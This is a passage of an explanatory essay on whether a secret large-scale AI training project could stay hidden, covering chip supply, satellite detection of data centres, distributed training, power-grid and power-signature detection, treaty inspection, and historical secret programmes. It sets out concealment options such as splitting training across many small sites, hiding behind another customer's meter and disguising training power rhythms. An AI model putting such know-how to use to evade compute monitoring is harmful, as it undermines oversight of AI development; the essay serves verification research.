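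Parshall's project would need a little over 2% of Huawei's chip output for one year. The estimate of that output is uncertain by far more than 2%, so nobody could spot the missing chips by comparing production with known sales.

If a secret project took a large share of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, Chinese companies would notice the shortage more than foreign analysts would. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. That is half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. The secret project would delay another company's data centre, and that company's staff might ask why.

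An analyst could also look for chips that known activity doesn't account for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* estimates from China's AI workloads that the country uses about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague had counted about 2.7 million from chip supplies and rented foreign computers. If a large secret project were using chips, supply should exceed known demand, but it didn't. However, the demand estimate involved a lot of guesswork, and even the small difference between the two estimates is five times the size of Parshall's project.

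The table shows how long each quantity of chips would take to perform 10^27 FLOP if all the chips were in one place and worked as efficiently as Parshall assumes. Huawei's chips would probably take longer in practice because their software is less mature.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parshall's hidden site | 20,000 | 2 years |
| Smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 22 days |
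| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 880,000 | 17 days |
| Untraced chips worldwide at the end of 2025 | About 1 million | 15 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 13 days |

On these numbers, a hidden project could get enough chips for one large training run. It would then need somewhere to put them.

### How analysts find a site

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public search for AI data centres. Its researchers usually begin with a news story, a company announcement or a rumour, then look for the building in satellite images.

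For example, they read in the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. They searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

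- **Cooling equipment:** rows of large boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building.
- **Backup generators:** a line of rectangular units, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- **A substation:** the equipment that connects the site to the electricity grid.

In the United States, permit documents often give further details about a data centre. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and power of its generators. Applications may also include blueprints and the owner's name.

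The researchers then use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers use:

computer power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ allowance for other sources of heat

Researchers counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons per minute. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

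The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips and 170 MW of power for its computers. In an August 2026 image, some of the cooling fans on one building had coloured smears around them. Spinning fans leave these smears because many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so the researchers concluded that the building was operating. But Huawei had not hidden the site, and analysts knew where to look.

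### How much Epoch AI has found

When Epoch AI launched its data centre database in November 2025, it estimated that the sites it had found accounted for 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the original wording, "an estimated 15% of AI compute".

The share has since tripled. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at 46%, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. In late November, the database contained 96 sites.

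The other half of the world's computing power is missing from the data because the researchers' coverage is limited, not because it has been deliberately hidden. They concentrate on the largest sites, mostly leave out those that opened before 2024, and have done much more work on the United States than on other countries. Only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version of the data were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources, not to a lack of Chinese data centres.

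The database is reasonable evidence against a secret American data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips, because it would be quite surprising for a site that large to be unlisted. It is almost no evidence against a secret Chinese one with 20,000 chips, since it would be normal for such a site to be missing.

### Why ten megawatts matters

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has tried to hide them. Smaller sites are harder to recognise because they use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

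| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Usual cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machines | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled machines on the roof or ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers on such a small building is very unusual.

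Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold relies on a single test, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. In that test, a program Joshua Clymer wrote to classify satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

Recognising a data centre in the right image is also much easier than finding one somewhere in a large country. Epoch AI's researchers have years of practice, yet they warn that they may never hear of some obscure sites, especially those below 100 MW. They also point out that Amazon's standard data centres, each of which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, have no obvious fans outside. An analyst who looks at a site of 10 MW or more would therefore probably recognise it as a data centre, but analysts may not have found every site of that size.

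Parshall's 32 MW site is about three times the threshold. The same computing power would need only about 17 MW with Nvidia's more efficient GB200 servers, but it would need more with Huawei's chips. At the Horinger site, each H100-equivalent uses about 2.1 kW, so 20,000 of them would use 42 MW before cooling. A Chinese project that avoided smuggled chips would therefore be easier to see from space, though harder to trace through sales records.

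Koopmanschap and Barten write that investigators could not completely rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They add that researchers have not studied concealment enough to be confident about what is possible.

### Underground and underwater sites

Much of that uncertainty applies to underground and underwater sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give a separate detection threshold for either. They list geophysical sensing, which measures signals such as vibrations and magnetic fields, as one way to find a hidden site. But they do not estimate the smallest site it could detect, and they warn that concealment can weaken the signals.

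Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a 32 MW site gives off about 32 MW of heat wherever it is. Building underground hides the computer halls, but the site still needs power and cooling, so the substation and cooling equipment, two of the signs Epoch AI looks for, could still help reveal it. Large excavations can also attract attention long before anyone installs a computer, as happened at Beijing Military City.

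An underwater site would release its heat into the water and have no fans for analysts to count in satellite images. They would have to look for its power cable, the substation on shore or the ships that installed and serviced it. A flow of one cubic metre of water per second would warm by nearly 8°C if it carried away 32 MW. The warming would be easy to measure at the outlet, but much harder to detect from a distance once the water had mixed with the sea.

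### What treaty inspectors could find

Inspectors with legal access to factories and data centres could do far more than outside observers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for policing an international AI agreement and divided the work into three tasks: preventing misuse of chips at monitored sites, ensuring new chips go only to those sites, and finding existing chips that somebody has hidden.

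They consider the first two feasible. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. If all else failed, inspectors could switch off a monitored site.

China is a problem for this plan because its manufacturers already produce less advanced AI chips without ASML's best machines and have started to make their own high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories or would have to estimate their output from outside.

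Finding existing hidden chips is the weakest part of the plan, and it gets harder as the forbidden training runs get smaller. Two of the proposals would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP, while Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would prohibit it above 10^24. At the speed Parshall assumes, an evader could reach the lower limit in two years with only 20 H100s. Satellites could not find so few chips, although Parshall argues that electricity data might help find even smaller groups.

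The inspectors do not exist today, so the lack of reports from them is not evidence against a current secret project. They could make a future one much harder to run.

### What intelligence agencies could find

Intelligence agencies can combine satellite images with intercepted communications, stolen documents and informants. They can use satellites without a foreign government's permission, but they would usually need permission to fly aircraft over a suspected site or collect its electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten write that it is unclear from public information how small a site the agencies could detect.

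Specialists interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* said that a gigawatt-scale project could not be hidden from foreign adversaries. Such a project would use about thirty times as much power as Parshall's site, so their judgement does not settle whether agencies would notice the smaller site.

The agencies might also keep a discovery secret to protect a source or avoid alerting the other side. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence than the public's that nothing has been found.

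Suppose that outsiders have a 40% chance of finding a secret Chinese site with 100,000 H100s and recognising what it is for. If they miss it, intelligence agencies have an 80% chance of finding it, and they make a quarter of such discoveries public. The chance that the public would have heard about the site is:

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 52%

Public silence would then reduce a 10% prior to about 5%, by the formula in the first section. An official who could read the agencies' files would have had an 88% chance of knowing about the site (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8). If the files contained nothing about it, the official could reduce the same prior to about 1.3%.

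If outsiders had a 10% chance of detecting a site with 20,000 H100s and the agencies had a 40% chance, the public would have only a 19% chance of hearing about it. Hearing nothing would then lower the prior from 10% to about 8%. These inputs are guesses, but a patient project with smuggled or domestic chips could most easily build a site of this smaller size.

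## Whether many small sites could be hidden

A hidden project could divide its chips among dozens of sites, each too small for satellites to recognise, and connect them over the internet. Splitting the chips up wastes computing power and limits the size of the model, and every site still needs electricity around the clock.

### How distributed training works

In ordinary training, thousands of chips combine their results and update the model after every batch of text, so developers keep them in one building. Distributed training lets separate groups of chips work alone for longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". It works like this:

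1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different text for a set number of steps.
3. The sites send one another the resulting changes and average them.
4. Each site applies the average change to the shared starting version, and the cycle begins again.

The sites can send less data by exchanging updates every 50 training steps instead of after each one, and by compressing the updates. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers sites with ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a modern data centre.

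The method works well in tests. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that DiLoCo cut communication more than a hundredfold and still gave slightly better results than ordinary training on the same amount of text. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a later version that lets the sites keep training while they exchange updates. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the sites that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

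But nobody has published a frontier model trained this way. The largest DiLoCo-based run that Rahman found produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. It used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixth of the estimated training compute for Kimi K2.

### What splitting costs

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a larger run would need. The table shows estimates for a two-year run at sites with the computing power of 16 H100s each. The first column excludes the computing that the project would waste because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

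| Useful training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Parameters in the model | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model in one efficient cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 × 10^24 | 7 | 160 billion | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 160 billion | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 | 2,880 | 180 billion | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 180 billion | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

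At 10^25 FLOP, the hardware costs about three times as much as it would in one place. Memory is a bigger problem, because each site normally has to hold a complete copy of the model, and sixteen H100s have only 1,280 gigabytes in total. Groups of sites can share a copy, though this lowers quality somewhat, but the model still has to stay fairly small. The project can then use its extra computing only by training that small model on far more text than is efficient. In the last row, $3.8 billion buys a model no better than an ordinary run could produce with about a third of GPT-5's estimated compute.

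These figures become much less certain as the number of sites grows. Rahman's formulas come from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, and the simulator extends them to up to 250 times as many copies. Faster connections also greatly reduce the number of sites needed. Using a slightly corrected version of the simulator and ten times the bandwidth per site, Parshall found that 298 sites would be enough for 10^26 FLOP, or about 130 without the memory limit.

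*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. That prediction depends on small sites leaving no useful trace.

### Looking for small sites on the power grid

Satellites could not find a site with only 16 chips, and Rahman wrote that sites this small would also escape electrical detection. Parshall tested that claim using American data on power use.

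Sixteen H100s and their servers draw about 26 kW including cooling, while an average American home uses 1.2 kW. A hidden site in a house would use about as much electricity as 20 homes, and it would probably need a second air conditioner running all year.

A business with its own meter is a better disguise. Parshall used a government survey of 6,436 commercial buildings, which represent 5.9 million across the country, and estimated that 943,000 of them use more than 25 kW on average. The amount of electricity alone would therefore not give the site away, but the pattern would:

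load factor = average power use ÷ peak power use

Most businesses close at night, so their load factor (average power divided by peak power) is typically about 0.5. Chips that train day and night have a load factor close to 1. Among 796 metered buildings that used at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, about 7,000 would look like a hidden site, and inspectors could visit them all. The real number could be quite different, because the 796 were mostly university and public buildings.

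Running the chips only half the time would make the pattern look more normal, but the project would need twice as many chips to finish on schedule.

Parshall also considered looking for sites from further up the grid, where one power line serves many customers. At a substation meter on the California Institute of Technology campus, a 26 kW load switching on at night would produce a jump seven to eight times the usual background noise. During the day, ordinary equipment caused bigger jumps.

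False alarms are a serious problem for this method. The United States has about 200,000 such lines, so a detector that raised one false alarm per line per day would produce about six million a month. Starting with the customers' own meters would be more practical.

### Cannabis farms and crypto mines

Utilities already look for hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were taking this power, at 20–40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and compared the power entering each line with the power its customers paid for. It reduced the theft by more than 80%.

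In Sacramento, the municipal utility gave police lists of customers whose power use averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what a 16-chip site needs. Chelan County's utility, in Washington State, had found 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency mines by March 2018. It looked for them partly by watching for large, sustained increases in power use.

These cases make it plausible that a utility could find a small AI site, but most of the criminals gave the utilities a reason to look by stealing electricity or running a business on a household account. A laboratory that rented an office and paid its commercial bill would do neither. Before it had smart meters, BC Hydro also caught perhaps only a tenth of the growers who were stealing electricity each year.

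China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining was less successful at first. In September 2021 the government ordered officials to analyse abnormal electricity use and trace mines to their physical addresses. Researchers at Cambridge University still attributed 22.3% of Bitcoin's computing power that month to China. This suggests that a state with full access to its own grid can miss a lot of mining, although the order was only weeks old and the figure doesn't show what a longer search could achieve.

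### Sites behind another customer's meter

A hidden site is much harder to find if it shares a meter with a factory, a hospital or another large customer. Parshall assumes that the site would go unnoticed if it used no more than a fifth of that customer's power. A 16-chip site would then need a customer that uses at least 128 kW on average, and the United States has about 235,000 of those.

Power data cannot single out these sites, so inspectors would have to visit hosts at random. They would need to find only one site to expose the project. Suppose they visit *k* of the *N* possible hosts. If every visit to the right host succeeds, each hidden site escapes with probability 1 − *k* ÷ *N*, and all *S* sites escape with probability:

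(1 − *k* ÷ *N*)^*S*

If *g* is the chance of success that the inspectors want and *q* is the chance that a visit to the right host uncovers the site, the number of visits they need is:

*k* = *N* × [1 − (1 − *g*)^(1 ÷ *S*)] ÷ *q*

A project with 130 sites could perform 10^26 FLOP in two years. For a 95% chance of finding at least one site, if no visit fails, the inspectors would need:

235,000 × [1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ 130)] ≈ 5,350 visits

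That is about 2,700 a year. The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, does about 30,000 inspections a year, so this would be a modest programme.

With fewer sites, the search becomes much harder:

| Hidden 16-chip sites | Training compute in two years | Visits needed if every visit succeeds | Visits needed if half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,313 | 10^27 FLOP | 540 | 1,070 |
| 130 | 10^26 FLOP | 5,350 | 10,700 |
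| 13 | 10^25 FLOP | 48,400 | 96,700 |

If a project used only one site, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the hosts, about 223,000. Yet one site is enough for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Kimi K2 on 10 billion tokens takes 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. At the chip speed in the first section, sixteen H100s could do this in about three and a half days if the project used a method such as LoRA to save memory. Random inspections could therefore detect a project trying to catch up with the companies, but they would be nearly useless against one adapting a downloaded model.

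Parshall's figures are also somewhat optimistic because they assume the power data would reveal every site that used more than a fifth of its host's electricity. In a test on 804 real meters, a very simple screen for unusual increases in power use missed roughly a fifth of such sites. Adding the missed cases to the pool of hosts would roughly double the number of visits. If half the visits to the right host also failed, inspectors would need about 21,000 visits to find the project with 130 sites. That is still only about a third of the number OSHA makes in two years.

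The project could put more chips at each site, but fewer than a thousand American sites could hide as many as 2,048 chips, which together use 3.3 MW. Twelve groups of that size could perform 10^27 FLOP in two years, and inspectors would probably find at least one group by visiting about 150 of the possible sites at random.

More sites also mean more people who might talk. Each of the 130 hosts would have to agree to the arrangement or fail to notice it, and Parshall expects technicians would have to visit each site about once a year to repair the servers. Electricians and internet providers might also notice an unusual installation.

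Watching internet traffic would help less. Rahman calculates that each site could send and receive less than 40 megabits per second. That traffic would be hard to pick out among ordinary household and office connections, and encryption would hide its content.

### Training inside a declared data centre

A project could also hide its training in a publicly known data centre by presenting it as other work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a power meter could reveal this.

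During training, chips alternate between heavy computing and a short pause to exchange results, typically about once a second, and the data centre's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Power use also varies when a model answers users' questions, but without such a regular rhythm. The researchers adapted an algorithm from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a rhythm even as its speed slowly changes.

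They tested the algorithm on five-minute periods of simulated power readings. When the operator did not try to hide the training, it detected at least 96% of cases, with false alarms in 1% of periods without a large training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, which modern equipment can easily do.

The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Most had little effect. The most successful one went undetected in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a real training run lasts weeks or months. After a day of observation, the algorithm caught 87% of the disguised runs and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of legitimate ones. Some of the remaining 13% would probably have gone undetected however long the monitoring lasted.

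In an experiment with a small language model, the disguise increased the computing needed to reach the same quality by 93%. The increase could be quite different for a frontier model, which would have more than a thousand times as many parameters.

The study's main weakness is that it used no measurements from a working AI data centre. Its simulation of training draws on published measurements, but the researchers had to design their own simulation of ordinary use. The algorithm also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, and in a separate test it flagged almost every example of five other activities with a similar cycle. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to inspect a data centre, but it would not prove that the operator had broken a rule.

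It is much harder to work out from power use how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

An inspector can measure how much electricity a site uses, but the same amount of electricity can support very different amounts of computing, because the energy per operation depends on the kind of arithmetic, the data and the chip's settings.

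The researchers measured these variations on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of all the computing the data centre could do in its declared mode. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. With the strictest additional checks, including repeating some of the declared work under the same conditions, this figure fell to 5.9%.

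If the same 5.9% limit applied to Colossus 2, which has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, an operator could hide the work of about 65,000 H100s, more than three times the number in Parshall's example of a hidden 10^27 FLOP run. Power meters are therefore better for detecting that a declared data centre is training something than for measuring how much.

A customer could also split a training run among accounts at several cloud companies. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that the companies could probably notice, since fewer than ten of them can run frontier training and they already record how much computing each customer uses. But they would have to compare their records, and the reporting system needed for that only partly exists.

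### What investigators can do today

Parshall's method needs reliable grid data, a legal right to inspect buildings, and a project that takes its power from the grid. Parshall did not study sites with their own generators. Such sites could avoid the meters, but they would need fuel deliveries or a large solar installation, which might attract attention.

In the United States, much of the data already exists because about 85% of commercial meters are smart meters, which can record power use at least hourly. But no law limits secret training, so utilities have no reason to search these records for signs of AI chips, and inspectors have no general right to enter the buildings. Such searches may also be challenged in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over Sacramento's use of household power records to find cannabis growers, although American law protects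 businesses less strongly than homes against such searches.

A private laboratory could therefore run a few dozen chips in an American office building today with little risk that its electricity use would expose it. Nobody has searched for such laboratories by their electricity use, so the lack of discoveries is not evidence that they don't exist.

Foreign investigators have even less evidence when a state controls its own grid. The Chinese government can read its utilities' records, but it has no duty to share them and could alter any it did share. It could also place the chips in military bases, universities or state-owned factories without having to persuade private hosts. An American government project could similarly use federal buildings, but private utilities supply many of them, and the utilities' staff could see the bills.

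A state would have little reason to use sites with only 16 chips. It could instead divide 10^27 FLOP of training among the twelve 3.3 MW sites in Parshall's calculation, which would need only about a fifth more chips than a single site. Each would be well below the 10 MW at which satellites reliably recognise a data centre. This would be one of the easiest arrangements for inspectors to find, but if the state didn't admit inspectors, outsiders would have to rely on spies, data on chip sales and people willing to talk.

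## What past secret programmes show about leaks and false alarms

People have revealed secret programmes that inspectors and satellites missed, but they have also raised convincing alarms about programmes that did not exist. The well-known cases are not a fair sample, because they omit the secrets that never came out and most of the suspicions that somebody checked and quietly dropped. They are still the best guide to how large secrets are exposed and what misleads the people looking for them.

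### The Manhattan Project

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The FBI checked their backgrounds. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, lived on site and could discuss their work only with close colleagues. Harry Truman heard the details only after he became president in April 1945. The public learned of the project that August, about three years after it began.

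Soviet intelligence knew far more about the Manhattan Project than Truman had before he became president. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a history that draws lessons for AI, reports that spies passed the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately delivered the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first nuclear test. Getting the design from a second source helped convince them that it was not American disinformation.

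American and British investigators identified Klaus Fuchs, one of the two most important spies in the Manhattan Project, only in 1949, after codebreakers decrypted Soviet cables. The project needed rare talent too badly to be selective in hiring, and several agencies shared the job of catching spies. The project's leaders also cared more about avoiding questions from politicians than about stopping espionage.

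Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for new staff. The Soviet bomb project is therefore a precedent for a secret state programme that builds on public technical material. But the Americans had deliberately left gaps in the report, and the Soviets filled some of them with stolen documents. The Soviets also needed a huge industrial effort of their own.

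### What Flerov noticed

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, worked out in 1942 that the West had a secret bomb project. He noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals and, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, concluded that Western scientists had classified their work on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin to recommend a Soviet bomb. Soviet intelligence confirmed that the Western project existed, and in 1943 the authorities recalled Flerov from the front.

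The gap he noticed was real. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement calling for the release of physics research withheld from journals during the war. The secrecy was also poorly hidden. TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

The disappearance of one important subject from the journals was much stronger evidence than a general drop in papers, since war had pulled physicists into radar and other military work. Flerov had helped discover a new form of uranium fission, so he knew what papers to expect. Silence was also unusual in his field. Before the war, British scientists had found the idea of scientific secrecy "entirely alien", according to Physics Today (1976).

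### Secrets that lasted longer

In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that public-key cryptography was possible in principle, meaning that two people could exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, reportedly in a single evening. GCHQ kept the work secret until December 1997, which was easy because it had needed only a few mathematicians and no equipment.

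The secrecy did not give GCHQ a lasting lead, though. American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977 and brought the technology into everyday use.

The Soviet Union set up **Biopreparat** in the early 1970s to develop biological weapons, soon after signing a treaty that banned them. It posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and did some genuine medical work. Western governments were suspicious, especially after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some respected Western scientists found plausible. The West learned the true scale of the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

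**Iraq's uranium enrichment.** After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret. International inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre without discovering the programme. Iraqi engineers used very large magnets, a method from the Manhattan Project. The United States had since abandoned the method and declassified much of the technology. Western analysts considered it obsolete, so they were not looking for it. They learned that Iraq was using it in 1991, from a defector and from inspectors who arrived after the Gulf War. The inspectors photographed the equipment on lorries while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

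Of the four secrets, Iraq's best supports the belief in hidden AGI programmes, because a state secretly built on published technology that experts had dismissed. A neglected public design such as OpenCog could appeal to a secret laboratory in the same way. But Iraq knew from the start that its method worked, because the Americans had already used it to enrich uranium for a bomb. Nobody has shown that OpenCog's design can produce AGI. Even with a proven method, Iraq had not enriched enough uranium for a bomb after nine years.

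| Programme | People | Hidden for | Hidden from | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Nearly 129,000 at its peak | About 3 years | The public, but not Soviet intelligence | An American announcement |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | A handful | 27 years | The public | GCHQ's own announcement |
| Biopreparat | Tens of thousands | About 15 years | Western governments, which had only suspicions | A defector |
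| Iraqi enrichment | Thousands | About 9 years | Inspectors and Western intelligence | A defector and post-war inspections |

### How likely a smaller project is to leak

These cases give some idea of how often people leak. If each of *N* people leaks at an average rate of *r* times a year and the project lasts *T* years, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − e^(−*rNT*)

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* names seven people who spied on the Manhattan Project or its Canadian branch. If the workforce averaged half its peak size over three years, that is one known spy for every 28,000 person-years. At this rate, a secret AI project with 300 staff would have about a 5% chance of a leak in five years.

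But most Manhattan Project workers didn't know what they were building. If only 5,000 people knew enough to give away anything important, the rate rises to one spy for every 2,100 years of work, and the chance of a leak from the same AI project rises to about 50%. For a team of 30, it is about 7%. The figure of 5,000 is a guess, but the higher rate is probably the better guide, since AI researchers generally know what they are working on.

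A leak need not reach the public. All seven spies worked for the Soviet Union, which did not want to tell anyone. An AI project could therefore leak to a foreign government within a year or two and still be unknown to everyone else a decade later.

### The missile gap and Iraq in 2003

In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. One official estimate from 1957 was that the Soviets could have 500 within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers, when they actually had about four.

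The analysts had seen the Soviets launch the first satellite, and they assumed that a rival who could build missiles and wanted an advantage would build as many as possible. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this assumption by boasting about his rockets. Many arguments for hidden AGI similarly infer that a state must be building it because the state has the motive and some of the means.

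The alarm over Iraq arose partly because intelligence agencies had missed its enrichment programme before 1991. In October 2002, American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The invasion in 2003 began a war that killed well over 100,000 people. After the invasion, more than a thousand people searched for the weapons and found that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and had not restarted the nuclear work.

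One important source was an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. He gave a detailed account and claimed to have worked on the project himself, but he had made the story up. The CIA had not been able to question him before the war, and almost nobody had checked the details he gave. An insider's story needs details that somebody else can check (see the first section).

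A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction. They tended to take missing evidence as a sign of skilful concealment. Anyone who treats a lack of evidence for secret AGI as proof of good security makes the same mistake.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

Another long-running suspicion was that the NSA had rigged elliptic curves, a type of equation that computers use to sign messages and set up secure connections. In 2000 the American standards agency, NIST, adopted a set of curves for general use. A standard scrambling function converts a number called a seed into one of the parameters of each curve's equation. The NSA supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification" (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). Sceptics feared that the NSA had tried seeds until it found curves that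 only it could break.

People who suspected the NIST curves had good reason to worry. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA did plant a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept the means to predict its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 supported their suspicion.

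NSA staff could not explain the elliptic curve seeds. The best explanation was that Jerry Solinas, a mathematician at the agency, had made them by scrambling a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and had then forgotten the wording. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) includes a prediction that finding the phrase would be devastating for the theory that the seeds were chosen maliciously.

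In October 2026 an internal Claude model took less than half an hour to find how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were made. Somebody had used an ordinary random number function started from the computer's clock, and the seeds did not come from a joke. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds. The seed for P-256, a widely used curve, came from a clock reading of 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997.

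This matters because it limits how much choice the NSA had. The best-developed theory of a backdoor required about 2^70 possible seeds to choose from. Suppose the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 usable seeds that followed:

2 × 365 × 86,400 × 16 ≈ 1.0 × 10^9 ≈ 2^30

That is about a trillion times too few. Valsorda concludes that the discovery completely rules out this theory. The program produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and he found no good explanation for the missing half. The factor of 16 is a generous allowance for this.

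Elliptic curves could be insecure even if the NSA picked their seeds honestly. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026), Anthropic found a weakness in this type of cryptography in October, and OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. If this brief report is right, the curves had a problem that was probably unrelated to how the NSA picked the seeds.

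By the end of November, some social media users were claiming that AI laboratories could factor large numbers quickly, which would break much of the internet's encryption. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*, dismissed the panic because Anthropic's newly published findings required computers that did not yet exist. Within a week, the American government and both companies confirmed that there were unpublished weaknesses (see the section on known companies). The rumours were exaggerated, but people who suspected the companies of withholding something were right. If EconoTimes has the dates right, word had got out within about two months.

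### Which kind of secret AGI would be

GCHQ's secret lasted because it was an idea on paper. An important new way to train AI could also start with two or three people who tell nobody. But Cocks could check his method with pen and paper, while an AI researcher usually has to train a large model to find out whether an idea works. If a project needs the tens of thousands of chips discussed in earlier sections, it looks more like Biopreparat or Iraq's enrichment programme, an industrial effort with a believable civilian cover. Adapting a downloaded model is a small job that could be hidden almost as well as GCHQ's mathematics, but there is little reason to think it would lead to AGI.

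Building AGI would take fewer people than building the atomic bomb did. A Hoover Institution paper (2026) estimates that it would take hundreds of elite engineers and data scientists. The paper adds that building data centres takes many more electricians and other skilled workers, but they need not know what the chips are for.

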